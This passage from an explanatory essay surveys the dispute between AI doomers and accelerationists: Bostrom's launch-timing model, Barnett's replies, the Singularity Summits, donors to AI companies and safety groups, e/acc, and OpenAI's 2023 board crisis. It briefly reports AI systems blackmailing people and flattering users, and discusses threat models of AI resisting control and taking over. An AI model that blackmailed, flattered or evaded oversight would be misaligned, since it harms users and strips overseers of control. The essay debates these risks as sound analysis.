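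The two camps also disagree about the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour as signs of alien drives, including blackmail by a Claude model, flattery of users by a version of ChatGPT, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that humans also blackmail, flatter and hold antisemitic views, so the list suggests human drives, and that most chatbots rarely behave like this. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares seem willing to accept superintelligent humans, so they should also accept morally similar machines. This is a fair objection to calling the drives alien, but it is less reassuring about safety, since a mind with ordinary human vices and unrivalled power could still do enormous harm.

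The title of Barnett and colleagues' essay refers to a further complaint, about how Yudkowsky and Soares treat the behaviour of today's chatbots. Millions of people use chatbots every day and rarely, if ever, find one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this friendliness weak evidence, because companies trained the chatbots to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare that to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to chatbots, because people know a lot about colleagues in general, and nobody selected this one over millions of trials for seeming generous. Still, it is a weakness in a theory if good behaviour today counts for so little and the decisive test may leave nobody alive to see the result. The optimists' forecast that present methods will keep working for systems far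 stronger than people has not faced that test either.

Much therefore depends on whether AI will pass through a long middle stage. Barnett and colleagues expect systems that can resist control only in some circumstances, and they compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which cannot take over the world either. They expect people to notice and fix problems during that stage, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. They cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which OpenAI made its models far more controllable by releasing them and correcting faults. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about enslaved dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, once mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Their argument depends on whether a system's behaviour while it is weak predicts its behaviour once it is strong, and hardly at all on the speed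 of the takeoff. Experience with weak systems can support the optimists' view that it does, but cannot settle the question.

The Mechanize founders do not claim that the risk is zero. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets them as expecting safety research to succeed, not calling it unnecessary. Whether a smaller risk is still worth taking depends on what would be lost by waiting.

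### Does delay or haste cost more?

Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that very advanced technology could let an immense number of people live happily in the reachable part of the universe, so each year without it means lives that never take place. An accelerationist could accept that argument, but Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should try to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible.

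A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that civilisation could flourish for a billion years, each as good as the last. Starting one year later would lose a billionth of the total. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain, on average, a hundredth of the total, which is as much as ten million years of delay would lose. A pause of a few decades would lose very little by comparison. This conclusion depends little on the exact figures, but it assumes that future people count as much as present ones and that the delay makes extinction less likely.

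Bostrom added that utilitarians who take a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway, should accept a modified version of this conclusion. He returned to the question 23 years later and found that the modification was large.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the effects on people now alive. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play goes on living. About 170,000 people die every day, he writes, and if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will die anyway. Yudkowsky made nearly the same argument for haste in 2000.

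The simplest version of Bostrom's model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left: global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would defeat ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases expected years of life when

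(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This gives *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent, the figure Bostrom reports. At exactly 97 percent, the average person can expect 42 years instead of 40. But this average combines a 3 percent chance of an extremely long life with a 97 percent chance of immediate death.

The break-even depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the same calculation would put the break-even at 33 percent. The break-even also falls if people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year, as many do. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which Bostrom uses as a medium case, his formulas make the remaining 40 years worth about 18 present years and the 1,400 years worth only about 33. The break-even for launching now rather than never then drops to about 44 percent.

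In practice there is also the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a constant percentage each year. Waiting then improves the odds, but some people die before the launch. Call the yearly death rate before superintelligence *m*₀ (1/40), the rate afterwards *m*₁ (1/1,400), the rate at which the risk falls *r*, and the discount rate *ρ*. It follows from his equations that the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

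(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*).

If the risk is below this level from the start, the best moment is now. The formula gives these thresholds:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch at this risk, without discounting | Launch at this risk, with 3 percent discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 44% |
| 1% | 69% | 37% |
| 10% | 19% | 15% |
| 50% | 3% | 3% |

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The best delay is about eight months without discounting and about 2.6 years with 3 percent discounting. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the delays are about nine and eleven years, respectively. When safety improves rapidly, people in the model hold out for a lower risk, because even a short wait reduces it a lot, but they do not wait long. The longest delays occur when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for.

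Bostrom also accounts for aversion to risk, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. This lengthens the delays somewhat, while a better quality of life after the launch shortens them. Giving priority to the worst off also favours an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. A cure for ageing that did not require superintelligence would favour a later one. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years.

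He also asks when a pause would do the most good. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have a system ready to launch, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety research, so he expects a burst of safety progress followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reaching AGI quickly, sometimes more quickly than would happen by default, and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

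The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on some of the assumptions. In the model, death rates fall for everyone on the day of a successful launch, with no time allowed for developing treatments or getting them to poor countries. Bostrom also notes in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe could stand for the share of humanity expected to die. On that reading, the simple calculation would justify a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of the population, provided the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept this, which suggests that people care about more than the average number of years lived.

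The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have influenced him most, was dismayed. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) observes that Bostrom still believes AI could cause extinction and does not want machines to replace people. But Bostrom has left out the future generations whose importance he did so much to establish. Häggström regards the restriction to existing people as a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom say that he was only working out what one perspective implies. Häggström argues that a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he postpones, particularly if a disaster may come before the sequel.

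Häggström also denies that the model captures what living people want. He is alive and cares about future generations, but the calculation leaves that preference out. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would not answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent, but would think the question mad. He cites no survey to support this guess. His objection does reveal a gap in the surgery comparison, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of the risk from a launch. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he points out that Bostrom does not mention consent. A long delay would also impose a risk of death on people who had not agreed to it, mainly the old and the sick.

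Bostrom acknowledges several of these limits. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work and writes that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said that other factors would matter in deciding which date was best overall. He added that he might never write the sequel about future generations.

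He is more definite about how a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit a later one, push research into secret or military programmes, or let cheaper hardware build up, making later progress more abrupt. It could also become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to spend some of its lead on safety, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. At the time of writing, he judged that any lead was only a few months.

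Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, goes further and rejects any appeal to the far future. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) notes that experts cannot agree on what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, and considers forecasts over billions of years worthless. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. That number is too high, since Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives about 620 million in ten years, but Barnett's comparison still holds. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk by ten points would save an expected 800 million lives, against about 62 million deaths in a year of delay, while cutting it by one point would save only 80 million, against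 the 620 million deaths in ten years. The comparison assumes that AI would prevent all those deaths immediately, and it counts only people now alive in the loss from extinction.

### Would it be a loss if machines replaced humanity?

Many transhumanists hope that humans will eventually turn into something else, so they cannot object to a posthuman world merely because *Homo sapiens* is no longer in charge of it, as most people would. To object, they need to explain why it matters how the successors came about or what they are like.

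The best case for machine successors builds on the transhumanist view of the mind as a pattern of information. If that view is right, it would be arbitrary to value the life of a conscious, curious and happy machine less because the machine runs on silicon. Hans Moravec called such machines "mind children" in the title of a 1988 book. Human parents also die and leave the world to descendants whose values they might dislike. If successors are far more numerous than humans and have richer experiences, someone who counts all well-being equally may find little to regret in the long run. Häggström mentions "AI successionists" who favour replacing humanity.

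Barnett calls human extinction "an absolute disaster" for the eight billion people now alive, but he denies that extinction caused by AI would be the kind of disaster Bostrom described in 2003. An asteroid that sterilised the Earth would leave nobody to settle space, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build a civilisation of their own and perhaps spread through the universe. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". On his view, the loss would mainly be the lives of the present generation, and he thinks it right to weigh those lives against the lives that faster medical progress would save.

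One reply is that the machines might not be conscious. Bostrom has described a possible future with technological marvels but nobody to enjoy them as "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this objection is confused because it assumes without justification that biological material has a special quality that computers cannot reproduce. But consciousness would not be enough, since a conscious machine could still want to fill the universe with images of Mickey Mouse. Barnett replies that the burden of proof is on the advocates of delay, who would have to show that waiting improves the far future permanently and does not merely postpone a transfer of power to machines that will happen anyway.

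On Bostrom's way of counting, replacement does not remove the problem as easily as Barnett suggests. Barnett cites an estimate that the future could hold far more than 10²³ human lives. Suppose a machine civilisation achieved 99 percent of the value of a human one. The missing 1 percent would still be worth more than 10²¹ lives, over a hundred billion times the number of people now alive. To avoid this result, one has to believe that the machines are as likely to do better than humans as worse, or refuse to let such distant quantities guide decisions. Barnett's scepticism about long-range forecasts therefore supports his conclusion better than his point about replacement.

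The dispute also depends on what kind of minds people expect AI to have. Yudkowsky and Soares predict machines with preferences that have almost nothing to do with human ones, so in their view a takeover would destroy nearly everything of value even if the machines flourished. Barnett and his co-founders think that training gives AI recognisably human drives. Someone who agrees with them has less reason to fear for the long-term future, but the harm to anyone such machines killed would be just as great.

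Goertzel cares most about whether people have a choice. In his 2010 essay he wrote that he would like to become superhuman and would like everyone else to have the same chance, but he did not want anyone forced into it. He wanted the "good old fashioned human race" to continue for as long as some people wished to belong to it. This is close to Häggström's demand for consent, although the two men disagree about whether to press ahead. Goertzel also thought that once people had linked their brains with advanced AGI, most of their old human ideas, including Friendly AI, would very likely seem ridiculous to them.

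## Where do they meet, and who pays?

Goertzel attacked the ideas of people who had invited him to speak and helped pay for his software, which was not unusual. From the late 1990s on, people who wanted superintelligence and people who feared it went to the same meetings, hired one another and approached the same few donors. Meeting programmes, grant announcements and company statements document many of these ties, but they are much weaker evidence of what anyone did because of those ties.

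### From mailing lists to institutions

The Extropian list and SL4 cost almost nothing to run. They mattered because people scattered across several countries could use them to find others who took superintelligence seriously, and some subscribers later worked together. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Bostrom recruited two fellow Extropians, the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler, to his institute at Oxford. Legg worked for Goertzel at Webmind, a New York start-up, about ten years before he co-founded DeepMind.

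The Singularity Institute also used SL4 to post announcements. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the list a press release for a free one-day event and told members to reply quickly because seats were going fast.

### The Singularity Summits

The institute founded the conference with Kurzweil and Thiel, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, which lists the talks from 2006 to 2012. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was one of the institute's main donors. His hedge fund, Kurzweil's website and a student transhumanist club co-sponsored the first Summit, which Thiel moderated with the institute's executive director, Tyler Emerson. The event later grew to two days, began alternating between New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and regularly drew more than 800 people.

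A Stanford co-organiser said in the press release that some people worked to hasten the singularity while others thought it unlikely, or "even dangerous and undesirable". The speakers' announced questions did not follow that division. Kurzweil, the keynote speaker and best-known optimist, was to discuss how humans would stay in control. Max More was to ask whether people's emotional and ethical intelligence would keep up with their cognitive abilities. Bostrom was to ask whether superintelligence might *reduce* existential risks, for instance by preventing a war fought with nanotechnology. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who thought people should leave human nature as it is, gave a talk called "Being good enough" by life-size video link from Maine.

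No speaker at the event favoured government regulation of intelligent machines, as the computer scientist Hibbard (2006) complained three days beforehand in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*. He thought the sociologist James Hughes was the obvious choice to represent that view. Hughes spoke in 2007, though there is no evidence that Hibbard's email influenced this. The organisers were open-minded about whether superintelligence would be dangerous, but less open to involving governments, which Yudkowsky still distrusted.

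Later programmes were similarly mixed. In 2007 Goertzel gave a talk called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try", and Yudkowsky spoke on "The Challenge of Friendly AI". The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the singularity would be a period rather than an event. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan, a well-known sceptic, debated Kurzweil. In 2009 Yudkowsky shared a panel called "Changing the world" with Thiel and Aubrey de Grey, who researches ways to end ageing. In 2011 Yudkowsky spoke on open problems in Friendly AI, and the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov spoke on his plan for immortality by 2045.

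Goertzel, a dissenter, wrote in the 2010 essay that the IEET republished that he had enjoyed all the Summits, felt privileged to speak, and applauded the institute for inviting people who strongly disagreed with it. His praise has some credibility because he was about to call his hosts' central idea potentially harmful, but they had also given him money and the title of director of research. He never directed anything except OpenCog in that role, and the relationship cooled when Michael Vassar succeeded Emerson and the institute lost interest in OpenCog. But Goertzel stayed on as an adviser, and he and Vassar served together on the board of Humanity+.

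The Summits gave the institute an audience that its papers on Friendly AI could not have attracted, and introduced investors to people who wanted to build AGI. After 2012 the institute handed the conference over to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, and concentrated on research.

### The builders' own conference

Goertzel and other researchers also ran a conference series on building AGI. It first met in Memphis in March 2008. Most speakers presented designs, but the proceedings of that first meeting include Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", which Muehlhauser later relied on when arguing against Goertzel. In 2011, when the conference met at Google's headquarters, Yudkowsky contributed a paper on the complexity of human values. In 2012 it met in Oxford, where Bostrom's institute held a companion meeting on the impacts and dangers of AGI.

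Believers in extinction risk published some of their main arguments in a venue that optimists had set up. They had few alternatives at the time. Most academic AI researchers considered AGI disreputable, whether one hoped for it or feared it, which gave the two camps a reason to tolerate each other.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom's institute at Oxford gave the subject academic standing. It began in 2005 with a small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist, gave the university. Bostrom's share paid for a few people for three years. At first they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly with European Union money. As machine learning improved in the early 2010s, Bostrom turned to AI, and the institute largely wound down its work on enhancement. His book *Superintelligence* grew out of one chapter of a planned book on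 catastrophic risks.

The institute supported the extinction-risk camp. It helped to start *Overcoming Bias*, the blog from which LessWrong emerged, and employed Toby Ord while he co-founded effective altruism. It also contributed to AI companies' products. According to Ough, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time there before they helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Leike and Christiano wanted to make AI do what people intend, and companies found that the same method turns a raw language model into a chatbot people will pay for. Dozens of the institute's former staff now work at leading AI companies, in think tanks and in government.

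It is harder to say whether Bostrom also inspired people to build superintelligence. Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Ough suggests that executives like Altman might have been less aware of the power of AGI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. This is possible, but Altman's praise shows only that he admired the book. Bostrom told Ough that it was too early to say whether the institute had done good.

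The institute's relations with the Faculty of Philosophy, its formal home, had deteriorated long before the institute closed. Its staff found the university unbearably slow. One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after the donor and the university had approved it. A former senior colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that the institute had also suffered heavily for being uncooperative. In late 2020 the university stopped the institute from hiring and fundraising. Staff asked their biggest donor, Open Philanthropy, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and by their own account this was badly received.

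In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a racist email he had sent to the Extropian list in 1996, after learning that Émile Torres was likely to publish it. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. The university closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says it told him that it lacked the administrative capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part. The university has not contradicted him. Ough clearly liked the institute. He had to rely largely on its staff because the head of the faculty declined to comment and the university sent only a general statement.

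### Puerto Rico, Asilomar and EA Global

Two speakers from the 2011 Summit, the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 the institute invited leading AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet people who worked on existential risk. Participants produced an open letter that called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, wording that both camps could accept. Shortly afterwards Elon Musk pledged $10 million for such research, part of which went to Bostrom's institute. Ough calls Musk's donation the first major funding for technical work on AI safety.

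A second meeting, in January 2017 at Asilomar on the Californian coast, produced 23 principles. One is that teams developing AI should cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety. Musk, Kurzweil, Bostrom, Tallinn and Demis Hassabis sat on a panel about superintelligence. The principles were not binding, and the companies whose leaders endorsed them went on to compete fiercely.

Effective altruists had held their own summits since 2013, when Tallinn gave a keynote address. The largest of their 2015 conferences, now known as EA Global, took place at Google's headquarters. Musk spoke there, and a panel discussed existential risk from AI. The journalist Dylan Matthews left worried that such risks were taking attention away from extreme poverty. EA Global gave the extinction-risk camp a chance to win over people who had joined the movement to fight malaria.

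### Berkeley today

Much of this social life now takes place at Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* calls it the rationalists' "default conference center and clubhouse". It has hosted The Curve, a conference that first met in November 2024 and is the closest successor to the Summits. The organisers deliberately invite people who disagree, including sceptics and people from AI companies, safety groups and government. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the conference in 2025 and published his remarks as "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear".

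Other events at Lighthaven are more one-sided. In July 2026 nearly 60 online video makers lived there rent-free on condition that each posted a short video every day. MIRI paid part of the cost, and Yudkowsky visited. The organisers told participants that they didn't have to mention AI, and one organiser said he would encourage a video against taking extinction seriously if someone felt that way. A reporter who watched hundreds of the videos saw none that argued this. At a protest in San Francisco that month, though, she saw a participant's poster demanding "our glorious transhumanist future back".

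Marc Andreessen had already called the inner circle of "AI doomerism" a "Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". His own venture capital firm had finished an eight-week course for content creators about two weeks earlier.

### How the AI companies began

The Summit led to Yudkowsky introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis, Legg took Hassabis to the conference and introduced him to Yudkowsky. This is consistent with the 2010 programme, in which Hassabis gave a talk on combining neuroscience and machine learning as a new approach to AGI, and Legg sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and Goertzel. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis walking to the podium that August, apparently trying to control his nerves.

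Hassabis met Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Hassabis had prepared for the meeting for a year and planned to use chess to catch Thiel's interest. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's book, on LessWrong, explains that Thiel liked the investment partly because it was contrarian, and that by late 2012 he declined to invest more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. Yudkowsky's part in the introduction is well documented, but that does not show that Thiel invested out of concern about safety, or that Hassabis would not have found another way to reach him.

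Musk's investment had more to do with fear. Around 2012 he told Hassabis that he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and soon bought a stake in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Tallinn's investment fund joined later rounds and ended up owning about 1 percent. When Google bought the company for $650 million, the founders insisted that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. But the sale left Musk with no control.

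In July 2015 Musk argued late into the night with his friend Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Page expected that humans would merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans. A few weeks later Musk dined with Altman and several researchers, and by the end of the year they had founded OpenAI. Musk and Thiel were among the backers who together pledged $1 billion. Tallinn was another early supporter, according to Fortune (2020).

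Open Philanthropy, the foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, followed in 2017 with a $30 million grant to OpenAI. It hoped mainly to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

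The Amodeis left OpenAI with colleagues and started Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei had objected to the commercial direction OpenAI took after its deal with Microsoft. Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million, led by Tallinn, with Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the other investors. In 2022 Anthropic raised a second round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist. Two of his closest colleagues also invested, as did Tallinn. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed later that year, and he went to prison for fraud.

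People have continued to move between the donors and the company. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on safety strategy. That year the trust that can appoint members of Anthropic's board included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Amodeis have nevertheless distanced themselves from the movement, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes. The original backers' money has become a tiny fraction of the total. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion, more than 500 times as much as in its first round, from investors led by ordinary technology funds (Anthropic, 2026).

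### Donors with a foot in both camps

The same names keep appearing as donors to safety work and as backers of AI companies:

| Donor | Safety and existential risk | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute, Singularity Summits | DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute, Future of Humanity Institute | DeepMind, OpenAI, his own xAI |
| Jaan Tallinn | MIRI, Future of Humanity Institute, many smaller groups | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic |
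| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, most of the field through Open Philanthropy | OpenAI (by grant), Anthropic |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Longtermist causes until late 2022 | Anthropic |

These people had different aims. Musk and Tallinn said they feared AI and hoped to affect how companies built it, whereas Thiel later turned against the safety movement altogether. Their motives can't be inferred from their investments alone, because an investor who wants influence over a dangerous technology buys the same shares as one who wants a profit.

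Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the most important donor to work on AI risk. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI", and discloses that Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder. The article uses METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, to show how closely people are connected. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and it has hired former Coefficient staff. It began as a project of Christiano's research centre. Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient.

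Geography explains part of this. Tallinn, whose donations funded $51 million in grants in 2024, is Estonian but gives much of his money to Americans. He says that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the Bay Area, apart from a few people at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. In a community this small, some grantmakers will have friends and partners among the recipients even if everyone behaves properly.

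Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks money has shaped opinions in one case. He calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, "misguided", and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. He may be right, but researchers could also have taken up the subject because they found it promising. MIRI's funding is evidence that donors with shares in AI companies don't fund only convenient views. MIRI wants governments to stop the kind of research that Anthropic does. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's giving.

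The AI companies may soon become the main source of money. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion so far, mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune and largely for causes other than AI. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient and OpenAI's foundation will probably be the two main channels for donations from new AI fortunes. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated the charitable assets of that foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. Giving away a tenth of that each year would amount to about $37 billion annually.

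The Next Web infers from an interview with Coefficient's chief executive that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", though the chief executive did not say this. If these donors do pay for most safety work, a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budgets of the people who check AI companies. Grant totals don't show whether those people would also soften their criticism while prices are high. Not every personal link bears on this question. The OpenAI Foundation hired a grantmaker from Coefficient in 2026, but Associated Press (2026) reported that his job was to fund health and the life sciences.

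## How did the disagreement become an open conflict?

For about two decades, the two camps could disagree and still appear together in public because few outsiders cared who was right. That changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Governments began to consider regulating AI, companies had products to defend, and each camp stood to lose if politicians listened to the other. A little-known movement that saw caution as the real danger already existed by then.

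### Effective accelerationism

A Twitter user who called himself Beff Jezos, after the founder of Amazon, introduced effective accelerationism in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. Nadia Asparouhova recounts in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* that he has admitted the announcement was partly a joke. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

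The movement's main theoretical text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), starts from thermodynamics. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture and degrade more usable energy from its surroundings. The *Notes* treat life as a product of this process, intelligence as a faster version of it, and capitalism as a larger-scale version, in which companies compete for resources and civilisation finds ever more energy to use. On this view, the universe favours futures with bigger and smarter civilisations, and people should help bring them about, which the *Notes* call following the "will of the universe".

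The *Notes* base their case against regulation on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they apply to any collection of organisms. Under the theorem, average fitness rises at a rate proportional to how much the members differ in fitness. If companies and technologies behave like a population, rules that make them more alike will slow their improvement. The *Notes* add that officials never have enough information to steer something as complicated as an economy.

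Émile Torres, who co-coined the TESCREAL acronym, objects in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that England's theory is highly speculative and that England does not extend it to economics. Torres also points out that a tendency in nature does not establish what anyone ought to do. A reader of the *Notes* made the same point with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will nourish the ecosystem.

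Using Fisher's theorem is also a problem because it describes a population that goes on existing. Bostrom had argued in 2002 that nobody can learn from an extinction, and variety is no protection if one of the variants kills everyone. The closest thing to an answer in the *Notes* is the remark that humans would never have evolved if earlier species had feared being succeeded, which will not reassure someone who wants humanity to survive.

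Verdon claimed a link to the Extropians when he named his company Extropic. Some Extropians recognised it. Giulio Prisco, who has called himself an Extropian since the 1990s, wrote in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (Turing Church, 2023) that the new movement gave him "similar vibes" and that he had looked for reasons not to join and found none. Torres, a critic of e/acc, agrees that it descends from Extropianism and calls it an updated version centred on AGI. The politics match too. The *Notes* describe an archipelago of "network states" competing for members, much as Tom Morrow had imagined free communities at sea.

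The *Notes*, however, credit the philosopher Nick Land with the founding text of accelerationism, and they distinguish e/acc from transhumanism by saying that e/acc has no special loyalty to biological life. Torres replies that most transhumanists have no such loyalty either. The more important difference is that Max More, the founder of Extropianism, wanted each person to decide what to become, whereas in the *Notes* people matter mainly as parts of a growing civilisation. In this respect e/acc is closer to the young Yudkowsky, who put the singularity ahead of humanity, than to More.

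### From the pause letter to the manifesto

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, issued by the Center for AI Safety. The same year, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions.

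Asparouhova thinks accelerationists were reacting mainly to technologists warning against their own work. Earlier generations of programmers had fought for the right to publish open-source software and cryptographic code. She traces the new timidity to the years after the 2016 American election, when the public turned against the technology industry and many people in it lost confidence in their work. This explains why e/acc appealed to people who had little to do with AI. Its supporters included Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up programme Y Combinator.

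Her account explains the movement's growth better than its origin. In July 2022, eight months before the letter, the *Notes* already complained about "anti-AGI factions" among effective altruists. Each side also helped alarm the other. In March 2023 the musician Grimes told e/acc's founders that they were "freaking people out" and driving nonprofits to campaign for regulation. One founder, writing as Bayeslord, insisted that the movement did not oppose alignment work, which he considered valuable reliability engineering, but added that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

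Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. In about 5,000 words, he promises an "intelligence takeoff", energy "too cheap to meter" and physical goods as cheap as pencils, and he ends with a list of enemies that includes existential risk, sustainability, risk management and tech ethics. 404 Media noted that he linked directly to two of e/acc's anonymous leaders and used their language. In the manifesto's best-known sentence, he calls the deaths that a slower AI industry would fail to prevent "a form of murder".

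Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked who was seriously proposing to slow down AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI might end. The question about medicine is fair, since the March letter had targeted only systems more powerful than GPT-4. The manifesto's charge also assumes that faster AI will save more people than it kills, which is the point in dispute. By late 2023, prominent people in each camp were publicly accusing the other camp of policies that would cause enormous numbers of deaths.

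### Five days at OpenAI

A month after the manifesto, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Employees protested, and within five days Altman had his job back. Three of the directors who had opposed him lost their seats: the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner, and Tasha McCauley.

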